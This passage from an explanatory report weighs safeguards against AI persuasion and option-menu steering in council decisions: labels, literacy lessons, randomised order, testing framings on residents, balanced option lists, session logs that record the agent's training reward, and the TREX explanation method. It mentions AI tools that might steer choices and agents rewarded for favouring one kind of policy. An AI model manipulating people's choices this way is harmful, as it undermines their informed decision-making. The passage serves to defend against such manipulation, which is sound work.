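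| Limiting the AI to human speed and message length | Removed its advantage over coached debaters | Hackenburg and colleagues |

Labels have done worse. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies labeled as written by an AI or a human expert. Most believed the labels, but the labels did not change how much the messages persuaded them. Dimara, Bailly and colleagues note that training people to avoid biases has had limited or temporary success, though *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a protective effect from a brief lesson. An instruction to be accurate would not solve the decoy problem, since D's scores are accurate.

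These experiments did not test the safeguards that suit a menu best. Randomised order came closest to being tested, because Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic varied the layout of their tables and charts between participants. They did so to keep order from distorting their measurements, and did not measure whether it helped anyone choose. In a council, each member would need to see the options in a different order on their own screen. If the chair projects one slide, everyone sees the same order and is steered the same way.

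Staff could easily try several framings, either by showing every policy in both deaths and survival rates or by giving different versions to different people and comparing the results. The second method needs many participants. If 15 councillors split into groups of seven and eight, a shift of 20 points is only one or two votes, which could easily be chance. With 300 residents in each group, chance would typically move the difference by about 4 points, so a shift of 20 would stand out. The service could therefore test its menus on residents before showing one to the council.

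Someone other than the supplier could choose the list of options. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even when both sides of a contest have equally good AI, the companies that build it could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A council could let each political group add one policy to the list and write the same number of facts about it. The list still wouldn't be neutral, but groups with opposing interests would choose what goes on it.

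A log should record every menu of options, the order in which they appeared, and every recommendation and question, along with the reward used to train the agent. An outsider could then rerun the session with other menus and see whether the tool consistently favoured one kind of policy, though this wouldn't undo any influence on the original choice. The training reward is the most important entry because it shows whether the agent was rewarded for favouring that kind of policy or just happened to favour it.

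Hiding decoys conflicts with showing people which policies were left out. One solution is to let the council choose from the Pareto front first, then show it the excluded policies with the reason for each exclusion, and reopen the choice if a reason seems wrong. The reasons should cover the policies' behaviour as well as their scores because, as Osika and colleagues point out, two water-management policies with similar expected results can carry very different risks of disaster.

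*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents a method that could help people see such differences. It records an agent's runs, cuts them into short stretches and groups similar ones. It then trains new policies, leaving out one group at a time, and measures how every objective changes. For a running robot, this could show that long leaps add speed and use up energy. For policy B, it might show that most of the cover comes from where vehicles wait at night. The tests used simulated robots, and nobody used the explanations to make a choice. Such explanations can also steer people, because someone still decides which behaviours to show first.
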